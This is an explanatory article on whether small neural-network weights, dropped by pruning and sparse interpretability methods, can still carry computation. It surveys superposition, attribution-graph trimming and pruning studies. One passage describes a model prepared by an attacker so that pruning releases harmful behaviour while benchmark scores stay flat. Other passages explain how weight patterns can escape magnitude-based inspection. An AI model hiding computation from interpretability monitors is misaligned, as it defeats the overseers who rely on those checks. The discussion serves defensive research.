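# Can computation hide in the small weights that sparse interpretation discards?

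## Small weights and what sparse accounts of a network leave out

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers, most of which are weights set during training. A large language model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to read. Most explanations of such a model therefore keep only a small part of it, such as the largest weights or the internal signals that most affect the output, and discard the rest as negligible. Can the discarded part produce some of the model's behaviour?

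Computation can hide in small weights, because many weights that are each too small to matter alone can together determine an output. Researchers have deliberately built models in which this happens. It is much less certain how often ordinary training produces such hidden computation, and the tests that usually accompany an explanation do not rule it out.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. When the network processes an input, each unit takes a value called its activation. A weight multiplies one unit's activation on its way to another unit. The receiving unit adds up everything that arrives and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total, such as ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. In an ordinary "dense" network, each unit is connected to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*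 (2025). A weight's contribution depends as much on the activation it multiplies as on its magnitude, or absolute value. For example, a weight of 0.01 on an activation of 300 adds 3 to the total, while a weight of 1 on an activation of 0.1 adds 0.1.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result back, so the list is a running total of what the layers contributed. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. Finally, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

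Transformers usually also have normalisation layers, which rescale the list to a standard size before the next layer uses it. The effect of a small contribution therefore depends on how large the rest of the stream is.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are things worth representing in text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses small networks to show how training can get round this shortage. In the paper, a feature is a property of the input, represented as a direction in the space of activations. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a network can fit in more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

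Two dimensions can hold five features if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions overlap by about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are absent, a readout along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.31 from each readout and setting negative results to zero removes this false reading, but also reduces the true feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. This correction fails when both neighbours of an absent feature are active together, so it works well only if features are rarely active.

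The nonlinear step is essential. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Superposition makes it harder to judge a weight's importance by its size, whether the weight is small or large. The connection between two features can be spread across many weights, none of them large. Other connections, called interference weights, exist only because feature directions overlap.

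### What each kind of sparse account drops

The plainest method puts a threshold on magnitude and sets every weight below it to zero. This is pruning, and the share of weights at zero is the sparsity, so that at 50% sparsity half the weights have gone. Everything small goes, whatever activations would have passed through it. (Better pruning scores take the typical size of the input into account.)

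Circuit methods instead start from a task and search for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that supposedly carries out that task. According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025), *Automated Circuit Discovery* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) begins with the full graph of connections and greedily removes the least important ones as long as performance on the task holds up. The removed connections need not be small, only dispensable on the examples that define the task.

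OpenAI did something similar with models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. One circuit decides whether a Python string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, using five channels of the residual stream, two MLP units and a small part of one attention layer. OpenAI calls the circuit's connections sufficient, because they still do the task when the rest of the model is removed, and necessary, because the model fails without them. These findings apply only to closing quotation marks and don't establish what the other connections do in other tasks.

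Dictionaries of features leave out something less visible, called the reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder uses such features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. Neither reproduces the original exactly, and the reconstruction error is the part they miss. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features can write to all later layers. Their largest one for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and an error of roughly 11.5%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder's features, the most likely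 next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, after the easiest cases had been removed.

Even a small reconstruction error can matter. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), after narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a restricted kind of data, the features that drive the new behaviour are the ones that contribute little to reconstruction loss. Including them in a dictionary therefore does little to reduce the loss it is trained to minimise. High evaluation scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

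Attribution graphs add another round of discarding. Such a graph describes how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and the reconstruction errors, and its edges record how much each node adds to the next. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues trim the graph as follows:

1. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
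2. They add up the strengths of all paths between nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. The sum A + A² + A³ + … equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, with I the identity matrix, and it gives each node's total influence on the output.
3. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it.
4. They score each remaining edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that account for about 98% of what is left.

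This typically leaves about 1 in 10 nodes and 1 in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the two thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph readable. Others have since adopted the same thresholds of 80% and 98%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies them after limiting the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, on the grounds that "remaining nodes are unlikely to be important".

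The choice of threshold matters. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance, that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or trimmed nodes.

| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
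| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, the graph therefore leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained. Other information is missing even before trimming, because the method holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at the values they took on the prompt and shows only active features. For example, when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but doesn't show how the model selected 1945, because that step ran through attention.

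### Three meanings of "small"

"Small" can describe a weight that is close to zero, a weight that has changed little since an earlier version of the model, or a part whose removal has little measured effect on the output. People easily confuse these meanings, but none implies another.

A weight near zero may be among those that changed most. Training uses gradients to adjust each weight, and *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) reports that in fine-tuning, the largest gradients tend to fall on small weights, for both language and image models. But even the top 0.001% of gradients did not all fall on the smallest tenth of the weights.

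A weight can also stay unchanged during training without being near zero. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) describes a common training set-up that stores weights at low precision. Rounding erases any update that is tiny compared with the weight, so the larger weights never change. Depending on the learning rate, rounding kept 36% to 99% of the weights in a small Qwen model frozen.

Small changes to the weights can have large effects. Shiromani compared the stages of training by how far each update shifts a model's next-token probabilities, relative to a random change of the same size. Direct preference optimisation, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, moves the weights by only a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of their overall size, but its updates shifted the probabilities 378 to 22,570 times as much as random changes did. Long stretches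 of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their overall size and had about the same effect as random changes. Because this comparison adjusts for the size of the update, pretraining may still have the larger total effect, since it moves the weights hundreds of times further.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Far more than 13 weights change, however, because the method spreads those numbers over many weight matrices through fixed random projections. In another of the paper's comparisons, the untrained model already scores 88%, which suggests that part of the gain depends on how the untrained model is tested.

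Most sparse accounts rely on a relation between a weight's size and its effect. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the two largest weights they had found to zero in each of five models, with almost no effect. For example, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed at 11.96. In five other models, they zeroed between one and six weights that earlier researchers had located by looking for extreme activations, and perplexity rose enormously, from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B. The weights zeroed in one of the unaffected models were larger than the largest ones in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), so magnitude does not explain the difference. The five unaffected models may still have critical weights, since the activation-based search did not cover them.

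Some small weights also have a large effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a feature that responds to line breaks. The direct connection from the line-break token to this feature was one of many weak ones, but it ranked near the top when they sorted the connections by effect on the output.

Whether an effect looks small also depends on the metric. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell moderately, from 73% to 60%, but its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024.

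### Three meanings of "negligible"

The weakest claim is that the discarded part is negligible on average, so removing it hardly changes the mean score on some test set. Most evidence for sparse accounts is of this kind. A stronger claim is that it is negligible on every input of interest, including rare ones. The strongest is that it would be negligible even if someone had arranged the weights to deceive whoever inspects them.

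A sparse account can match the network well on average and still fail badly on individual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Random testing finds such failures slowly. If the discarded part changes the answer on one prompt in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of those prompts.

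The problem is worse when someone arranges the weights deliberately. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) presents a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an attacker had prepared so that pruning would release harmful behaviour. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time before pruning and 75.5% of the time after a standard method removed the 20% of weights with the lowest scores. The average over five ordinary benchmarks moved only from 71.9 to 72.0, which would suggest that the removed weights were negligible.

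The claim one needs depends on what the explanation is for, and such explanations now have practical uses in safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens and to investigate incidents afterwards, partly because models' written reasoning may become less reliable evidence of what they compute. An investigator who wants to know why a model took one harmful action needs the discarded part to have been negligible on that transcript, and good averages over other transcripts help very little. A monitor has to work on the rare inputs where something goes wrong. A company that takes over a model from a source it does not trust needs the strongest claim. A good average over ordinary prompts is hardly evidence in that case, because whoever arranged the weights could have checked the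 model on the same prompts first.

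## Arithmetic: how small weights can add up to a large effect

A magnitude threshold selects weights by size alone, but a weight's effect also depends on the size of the activation it multiplies, whether the unit's many inputs reinforce or cancel one another, and what later layers do with the total. Any of these can make a small weight matter.

### A small weight on a large activation

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.01 added 3 to a unit's total because it multiplied an activation of 300. If the same unit also receives an activation of 0.2 through a weight of 0.5, that adds only 0.1. Any magnitude threshold between 0.01 and 0.5 keeps the larger weight and discards the smaller one, which contributes about 97% of the total.

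A pruning score that multiplies each weight by the typical size of its activation can still rank a small weight too low if that activation is rarely large. For example, a weight of 0.01 might multiply an activation that is 300 on one input in 10,000 and zero on all the others. The activation's root mean square, a common measure of typical size, is 300/√10,000 = 3, so the weight scores 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. A weight of 0.5 whose activation is always 0.2 scores 0.1 and ranks higher. On the rare input, however, the small weight contributes 0.01 × 300 = 3, which is 30 times the large weight's contribution of 0.1.

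The largest effect that a given change in the weights can have on a whole layer's output also grows in proportion to the length of the layer's input vector (Evans and Tanner, 2026, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*).

### Many small weights that agree

Suppose a unit has 10,000 incoming weights, each either 0.001 or −0.001, and every input is 1 or −1. If the signs of the inputs are unrelated to the signs of the weights, most of the products cancel. The sum of n random terms of size w is typically about w√n, which here is 0.1. If every input has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the sum is wn, or 10. The ratio between the two sums is √n, which grows as networks get wider.

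The total can be large even if only a small majority of the signs agree. If 55% agree, the total is 0.001 × (5,500 − 4,500) = 1, ten times the typical value. Random inputs would reach that total about once in 10²³ tries. An input built to match the weights reaches it every time, as does any natural input whose activations happen to follow the same pattern.

The unit can also output exactly zero on ordinary inputs if it has a ReLU and a constant offset of −1. The total on those inputs is then close to −1, and the ReLU turns it into zero. On the matching input, the unit outputs 9. Setting all 10,000 weights to zero would therefore leave its output on ordinary inputs exactly the same.

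The same calculation works for a whole matrix. A matrix's largest stretching factor is the most by which it can lengthen any input vector. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with entries of size 0.001 and random signs, it is about 2 × 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.13. If all the entries have the same sign, it is 0.001 × 4,096, or about 4.1. Both matrices multiply the length of a random input by 0.064 on average (again as a root mean square). Their largest stretching factors differ because the same-sign matrix does all its stretching in one direction, while the random matrix spreads it over thousands.

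Weights with mixed signs can produce the same effect, and they are harder to spot than a matrix in which every entry has the same sign. Suppose every row and every column has a secret sign, and each entry's sign is the product of its row's sign and its column's sign. About half of the entries are then negative, and a histogram of the weights looks like the histogram for random signs. The largest stretching factor is still 4.1, for an input that matches the column signs. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix down into input directions, output directions and the factors that connect them. It would reveal the pattern immediately, but the magnitudes of the weights would not.

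### Magnitude as bookkeeping

The size of a weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and offset by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. An incoming weight of 0.5 becomes 0.0005, and an outgoing weight of 0.2 becomes 200. Discarding weights smaller than 0.01 would remove neither weight from the original network, but it would remove the incoming one from the rescaled network.

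Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, measured how rescaling affects pruning. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, then rescaled its channels by randomly chosen factors of 1, 128 or 4,096 and adjusted the next layer to compensate. They pruned the network, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and trained it again with the pruned weights held at zero.

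For comparison, they pruned by path magnitude, a score that rescaling cannot change. A path is a chain of connections from an input to an output, and its value is the product of its weights. In the example above, the product of the two weights is 0.1 both before rescaling (0.5 × 0.2) and after (0.0005 × 200). A weight's path magnitude is the sum of the absolute values of all the paths through it. The table shows accuracy after pruning, in percent; the unpruned network scored 67.7%.

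| Weights pruned | Magnitude | Magnitude, after rescaling | Path magnitude, with or without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| 60% | 68.2 | 57.5 | 67.9 |
| 80% | 66.5 | 15.8 | 66.0 |

Rescaling ruined magnitude pruning at high sparsity, though it didn't change what the network computed. But on the network as trained, plain magnitude did slightly better than path magnitude at every sparsity level. This is probably because Gonon and colleagues trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. If an incoming and an outgoing weight must have a product of 0.1, the penalty is lowest when both are about 0.32, and their squares add up to 0.2. For weights of 0.0005 and 200, the squares add up to about 40,000. Weight decay therefore pushes ReLU networks away from lopsided scales, so an extreme imbalance is more likely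 to have been introduced by a person.

Path magnitude adds absolute values, so it counts two paths as important even if they always cancel. It also doesn't account for how large the activations are on real data.

The framework of Gonon and colleagues does not cover attention, but transformers have exact symmetries too. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix, averages over tokens and multiplies by an output matrix. The steps between the two matrices are linear in the values, so any invertible change to the first matrix can be undone in the second. In most MLP layers, however, rescaling the input to the activation function and undoing it at the output changes the result. For example, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, turns 1 into 0.84, but dividing the input by 1,000 and multiplying the output by 1,000 gives 0.50.

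| Part of a transformer | Changes to the weights that leave the function intact |
|---|---|
| Values and outputs of an attention head | Any invertible transformation, undone in the output matrix |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible transformation, undone on the other side; with rotary position encoding, only scaling and rotation within pairs of coordinates |
| MLP with ReLU | Scaling of each unit, undone in its outgoing weights |
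| MLP with GELU or SiLU | No such scaling |
| Gated MLP, which multiplies two branches together | Scaling of the branch without the activation function, undone in the outgoing weights |
| Adjustable gains in normalisation layers | Scaling of each gain, undone in the weights that read from it |

A change of coordinates can turn one large weight into many small ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a transformation to a word embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model. In a transformer whose normalisation layers only adjust length, this works for the whole residual stream if the transformation is a rotation and the layers' gains have first been absorbed into the neighbouring weights. For example, a unit might read one of 4,096 channels through a weight of 1. After a suitable rotation, it reads all 4,096 channels through weights of 1/64, or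 about 0.016 each, so the connection is no longer sparse even though the model's predictions are unchanged.

These equivalences assume exact numbers, but computers round. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest number with full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, and some systems replace anything smaller with zero. In a 2017 post for OpenAI, *Nonlinear Computation in Deep Linear Networks*, Jakob Foerster used this to make a nominally linear network compute nonlinear functions. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, but when the values are close to 10⁻³⁸, the jump to zero acts as a crude activation function. Ordinary gradients are calculated as if the network were linear, so Foerster instead trained it by trying random changes to its weights. It classified 96.7% of unseen handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92% for the same network with ordinary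 training. Normal models do not operate near this range, but the example shows that no fixed size is too small to matter.

### Computation spread thinly by design

In the examples so far, small weights served one unit or one direction. The theory of computation in superposition concerns how many different functions a layer can compute at once if they all share its units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a layer that receives m yes/no features and must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious solution gives each pair its own unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 units for 1,000 features.

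Far fewer units are enough if only a few features are present at a time. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer with random, untrained weights is wide enough, each AND can be closely approximated by a weighted sum of its units. They use weights drawn from a bell curve, but a simpler version with random weights of 1 and −1 shows why this works. In a layer of 10,000 units, any two features have weights of the same sign in about half of the units and opposite signs in the other half.

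- If both features are present, half of the same-sign units receive 2 and half receive −2, so after the ReLU they average 1. In the opposite-sign units the two contributions cancel, and the average is 0.
- If only one is present, half of the units in each group receive 1 and half receive −1. Both groups average 0.5.
- If neither is present, both groups average 0.

The average of the same-sign group minus the average of the opposite-sign group is therefore the AND. The next layer computes this by weighting each same-sign unit by 1/5,000 and each opposite-sign unit by −1/5,000. All 10,000 weights have a magnitude of 0.0002, and because the signs are random, the result is typically off by only 0.01 to 0.02. Every other pair can use the same 10,000 units with a different pattern of signs.

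In the theorem, the weights that read out each AND are about √s/d in size, where s is the largest number of features present at once and d is the number of units. Doubling the width halves every readout weight without making the function less important. All the weights for one AND are the same size, so a magnitude threshold either keeps the whole computation or deletes it.

Hänni and colleagues warn that if random weights already contain every AND, then finding a concept in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. Similarly, a pattern in the small weights that could compute something may not affect the model's answers.

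Computation in superposition also doesn't require small weights. In another construction by Hänni and colleagues, each unit reads a small random subset of the features through weights of exactly 1, and all its other weights are zero, so discarding small weights doesn't change that layer. This construction's guarantee is also very loose at realistic sizes. It requires on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² units for m features, where ε is the permitted error. With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, the numerator alone is 5.2 million for 1,000 features, ten times as many units as the obvious solution needs.

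Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a minimum size for such a network. If the weights alone determine which function from some family a network computes, they must hold enough bits to distinguish that function from the others. There are about 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose an ordered list of 1,000 different ANDs from the pairs of 1,000 features, so the weights need about 18,900 bits. In general, computing m′ outputs takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least about √(m′ log m′) units. Adler and Shavit also construct networks close to this minimum, with about √m′ · log m′ units.

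This limits pruning, because a network compressed below the minimum can't compute everything it did before. But the limit is on bits, and a weight of 0.001 can hold as many bits as a weight of 1, so the limit gives no reason to look for the information in the small weights in particular. It also has no bearing on a trained network that is much larger than it needs to be.

The most precise results so far confirm that the absolute size of the weights is irrelevant. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store m features as random directions in a vector of d numbers, with k features present at a time, and ask how large d must be for threshold units to read every pairwise AND correctly. Each reading picks up interference of order √(k/d) from the other features, the same random-sign sum as before. For a million features with 20 present, their formulas give a d of roughly 3,200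 to 4,700, depending on where the units set their cut-off. These formulas are exact only in the limit of very large networks, and each of the half a trillion ANDs needs its own readout unit. Multiplying a unit's weights and cut-off by the same number doesn't change its output, because accuracy depends on the distance between the signal and the cut-off relative to the interference.

In this set-up, deleting small weights can have little effect up to a point and then stop a unit from working. A unit that computes the AND of two features has weights equal to the sum of their two directions. Its total is about 2 when both features are present and 1 when only one is, so a natural cut-off is 1.5. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical weight is about 0.02. Deleting the smaller half of the weights removes only 7% of the signal, because the weights follow a bell curve and those in the smaller half are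 much smaller than the rest. The total for two features falls to 1.86, and the unit still works. Deleting the smallest 80% removes 35% of the signal. The total falls to 1.3, and the unit no longer fires unless someone lowers the cut-off. If all the weights were the same size, deleting half of them would remove half of the signal, which is enough to make the unit fail.

### What training finds in small networks

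All of these constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. So far, direct evidence on whether it does comes mostly from very small networks.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 units to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Training produced a dense solution instead of the sparse construction with weights of 0 and 1. Every unit contributes to every output, much as in the sorting by signs above. Each unit's weights take only two values, for example 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. The network used this dense solution even when it had enough units to give each pair its own.

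The smaller weights contribute most of the signal in this example. In Newgas's simplified account of the circuit, which leaves out interference from other inputs, the signal for an AND is 0.25, and setting the weights of 0.1 to zero reduces it to 0.05. Newgas explains that only the signs and the ratio of the two values matter, and that weight decay pulls their size towards about 1/√d. The same circuit would therefore have weights of around 0.1 in a layer of 100 units and 0.01 in a layer of 10,000. When ten or more inputs were active at a time, training began to produce solutions that did not properly compute the ANDs.

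Results were quite different in another toy task, where a network with 50 units has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, few of which are active at once. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), researchers first took this task as an example of computation in superposition, until Bhagat and colleagues argued that the trained network mostly relied on a quirk of the set-up that mixes the inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the quirk in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Trained on the usual squared error, the network learned half of the functions perfectly and did not learn the other half. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well.

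In that second network, the computation is mainly in the large weights. Each input connects to between five and seven units with weights of about 0.34, and to all the others with weights of about −0.02. The five to seven strongly connected units serve as the input's code. The small weights make up 89% of the input layer but contribute about 3% of its sum of squares. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put one input's activation values on the units of another input's code, the network always gave its strongest output for the second input. Removing all weights smaller than 0.1 in magnitude would leave these codes almost untouched, even though the network computes twice as many functions as it has units.

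Superposition in a trained network does not prove that its small weights matter. The task, the error measure and the number of active inputs all affect where the computation ends up, and a language model differs from these toy models in all three. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own small networks that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the same uncertainty applies here. Because small weights can add up, a weight's size alone doesn't make it negligible, but only experiments on a particular model can show whether its small weights do anything.

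## Experiments that delete small weights from ordinary models

The most direct experiment is to set a model's small weights to zero and see what the model can no longer do. Engineers have done this for decades, mostly to reduce the compute needed to run models. Their results depend heavily on the pruning score, the number used to judge which weights are unimportant.

### How pruning scores work

The simplest score is magnitude. It needs no data, because it takes no account of what passes through a weight.

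Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990, estimates how much the training loss would rise if a given weight were deleted. At the end of training the loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero and the rise depends on its curvature. The estimated rise from deleting a weight w is ½hw², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. The estimate can therefore be high for a small weight if h is large. The formula treats each weight separately, so it misses the joint effect of deleting several.

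Finding the curvature of the whole loss takes a lot of computation for a large language model, so newer methods work on one layer at a time and estimate how much a deletion changes that layer's output on a sample of text. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, which scores a weight as |w| · ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the norm of the weight's input (the square root of its summed squares over the sample). Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same unit, and it leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

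*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) also accounts for correlations between inputs. If two inputs rise and fall together, adjusting the weight on one can compensate for deleting the weight on the other. Let H be the matrix of summed products of every pair of inputs, plus a small constant on the diagonal for stability. The score of the weight w on input m is w²/[H⁻¹]ₘₘ. Because 1/[H⁻¹]ₘₘ measures how much of input m cannot be predicted from the other inputs, the score is the squared error that remains after the best possible adjustment of the other weights. SparseGPT then makes this adjustment by adding −w/[H⁻¹]ₘₘ times column m of H⁻¹ to the unit's weights. To save time, it goes through the weight matrix column by column and adjusts only the columns it has not yet reached.

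The scores can disagree completely. Suppose a unit has three inputs, each averaging zero. Input A has a typical size of 10, while B and C have a typical size of 1. A and C have a correlation of 0.9, and B is unrelated to both.

| Score (per token) | A | B | C | Deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | A |
| Wanda | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| SparseGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | C |

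Deleting A without adjusting the other weights causes a mean squared error of 1.0, four times the error from deleting B. SparseGPT deletes C, the largest weight, because A carries most of the same information, and it raises the weight on A from 0.1 to 0.172 to compensate. C's score is 0.8² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.12. Optimal Brain Damage would choose B, as Wanda does, if the loss depended on the unit's output in a simple quadratic way. Optimal Brain Damage and Wanda can differ when comparing weights across units, because the loss is more sensitive to some units than to others.

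If a model still works after SparseGPT prunes it, the remaining weights can be adjusted to replace the deleted ones, but the deleted ones may still have contributed to the original model's computation. Wanda gives a cleaner test because it deletes weights without changing the others.

### How much a network can lose

The case that small weights are redundant is strong when judged by average performance. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of an image classifier at each of several sparsity levels. The unpruned copies averaged 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Copies with the smallest half of their weights removed averaged 75.9%, and copies with the smallest 90% removed averaged 72.6%. They pruned gradually during training, which gave the remaining weights time to adapt.

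Large language models can lose many of their weights and still perform well without retraining. Frantar and Alistarh removed half of the weights in the linear layers of OPT-175B, and its perplexity improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21. In the smallest model of the same family, with 125 million parameters, perplexity worsened from 27.7 to 36.9. Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-65B's weights with the pruning method Wanda, and its average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 67.0% to 66.7%. Its perplexity, however, rose from 3.56 to 4.57, so the deleted weights had been improving its predictions in ways that task accuracy did not measure.

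The safe level of sparsity varies between models. More recent results are less favourable, although they come from smaller models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied Wanda to Llama 3.2 1B, and perplexity rose from 17.7 to 20.9 at 30% sparsity and to 53.1 at 50%. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) pruned an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Its average on three reasoning tests fell from 65.2% to 64.1% at 30% sparsity and to 49.3% at 50%.

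### Why magnitude fails on large language models

Plain magnitude pruning does much worse. When Frantar and Alistarh used it to remove half of OPT-175B's weights, perplexity rose to about 43,000. The model tolerated about 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. The damage was much smaller in LLaMA-2-13B. When Sun and colleagues removed half of its weights this way, perplexity rose only from 4.57 to 6.37.

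Large language models have a few channels whose activations are about 100 times as large as the rest, so a magnitude threshold deletes small weights that contribute a lot. A comparison by Sun and colleagues on LLaMA-7B, whose perplexity before pruning is 5.68, tests this explanation. Pruning 50% of the weights by magnitude raised perplexity to 17.29 when they ranked all the weights in a layer together, but only to 8.86 when they ranked each weight against others that multiply the same input. In the second case, magnitude and Wanda choose identical weights because the input norm is the same for every weight in a group. Wanda's usual grouping gave 7.26. Most of the damage from magnitude pruning therefore came from comparing weights whose inputs differ in size.

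This is good evidence that some small weights matter in ordinary models, for the first arithmetical reason given earlier. Because Wanda keeps many of the smallest weights, a model's tolerance of Wanda pruning doesn't show that it would tolerate losing them.

Taking activations into account does not always help. In Gemma 3 1B, Borobia and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity from 64 to 333 after magnitude pruning at 30%, and to 822 after Wanda. The sample of text used in pruning also matters, because a weight that looks negligible on one kind of text may be needed for another. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, improved the pruning of reasoning models by including the models' own reasoning in the sample. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that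 two 1.5-billion-parameter models lost 28 and 32 points of accuracy when weights were scored by their importance for the final answer instead of for the reasoning before it. Perplexity did not reliably reflect the damage.

### The Junk DNA study

*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) proposes that small weights hold knowledge that a model needs for difficult tasks but not for easy ones. The name refers to DNA that codes for no protein and that biologists once regarded as useless. To test the hypothesis, Yin and colleagues pruned RoBERTa, an older language model, and two sizes of the chat model Vicuna, and varied task difficulty in six ways.

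| What they varied | Easier | Harder | Model and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for fine-tuning | More | Less | RoBERTa, language-understanding tasks |
| Answer options | 2 | 4 | Vicuna-7B, MMLU exam questions |
| Text supplied with the question | Short passage containing the answer | Long passage, or none | Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 5 | 0 | Vicuna-7B, MMLU |
| Gap between human and model scores | 18% (PIQA) | 60% (OpenBookQA) | Vicuna-13B |
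| Form of the answer | Multiple choice | Stating a fact | Vicuna-7B, MMLU and FreebaseQA |

They expressed each loss as a fraction of the unpruned model's score. In all six settings, the same amount of pruning caused a larger loss on the harder version. On MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt, they could remove the smallest 14% of the weights without loss, but with no examples the same deletion lowered the score. On some tasks, removing 10% to 20% caused a large drop.

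Yin and colleagues then examined whether fine-tuning could repair the damage. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in four ways: normally, with the small weights frozen at their original values, with the small weights fixed at zero, and with the small weights set to zero but allowed to change. Both versions that started from the original values did better than both versions that started from zeros, and Yin and colleagues called the loss irreversible. On easier tasks, they could freeze the smallest 90% of the weights without hurting performance. The values that the small weights had acquired in pretraining therefore mattered much more than the freedom to change them.

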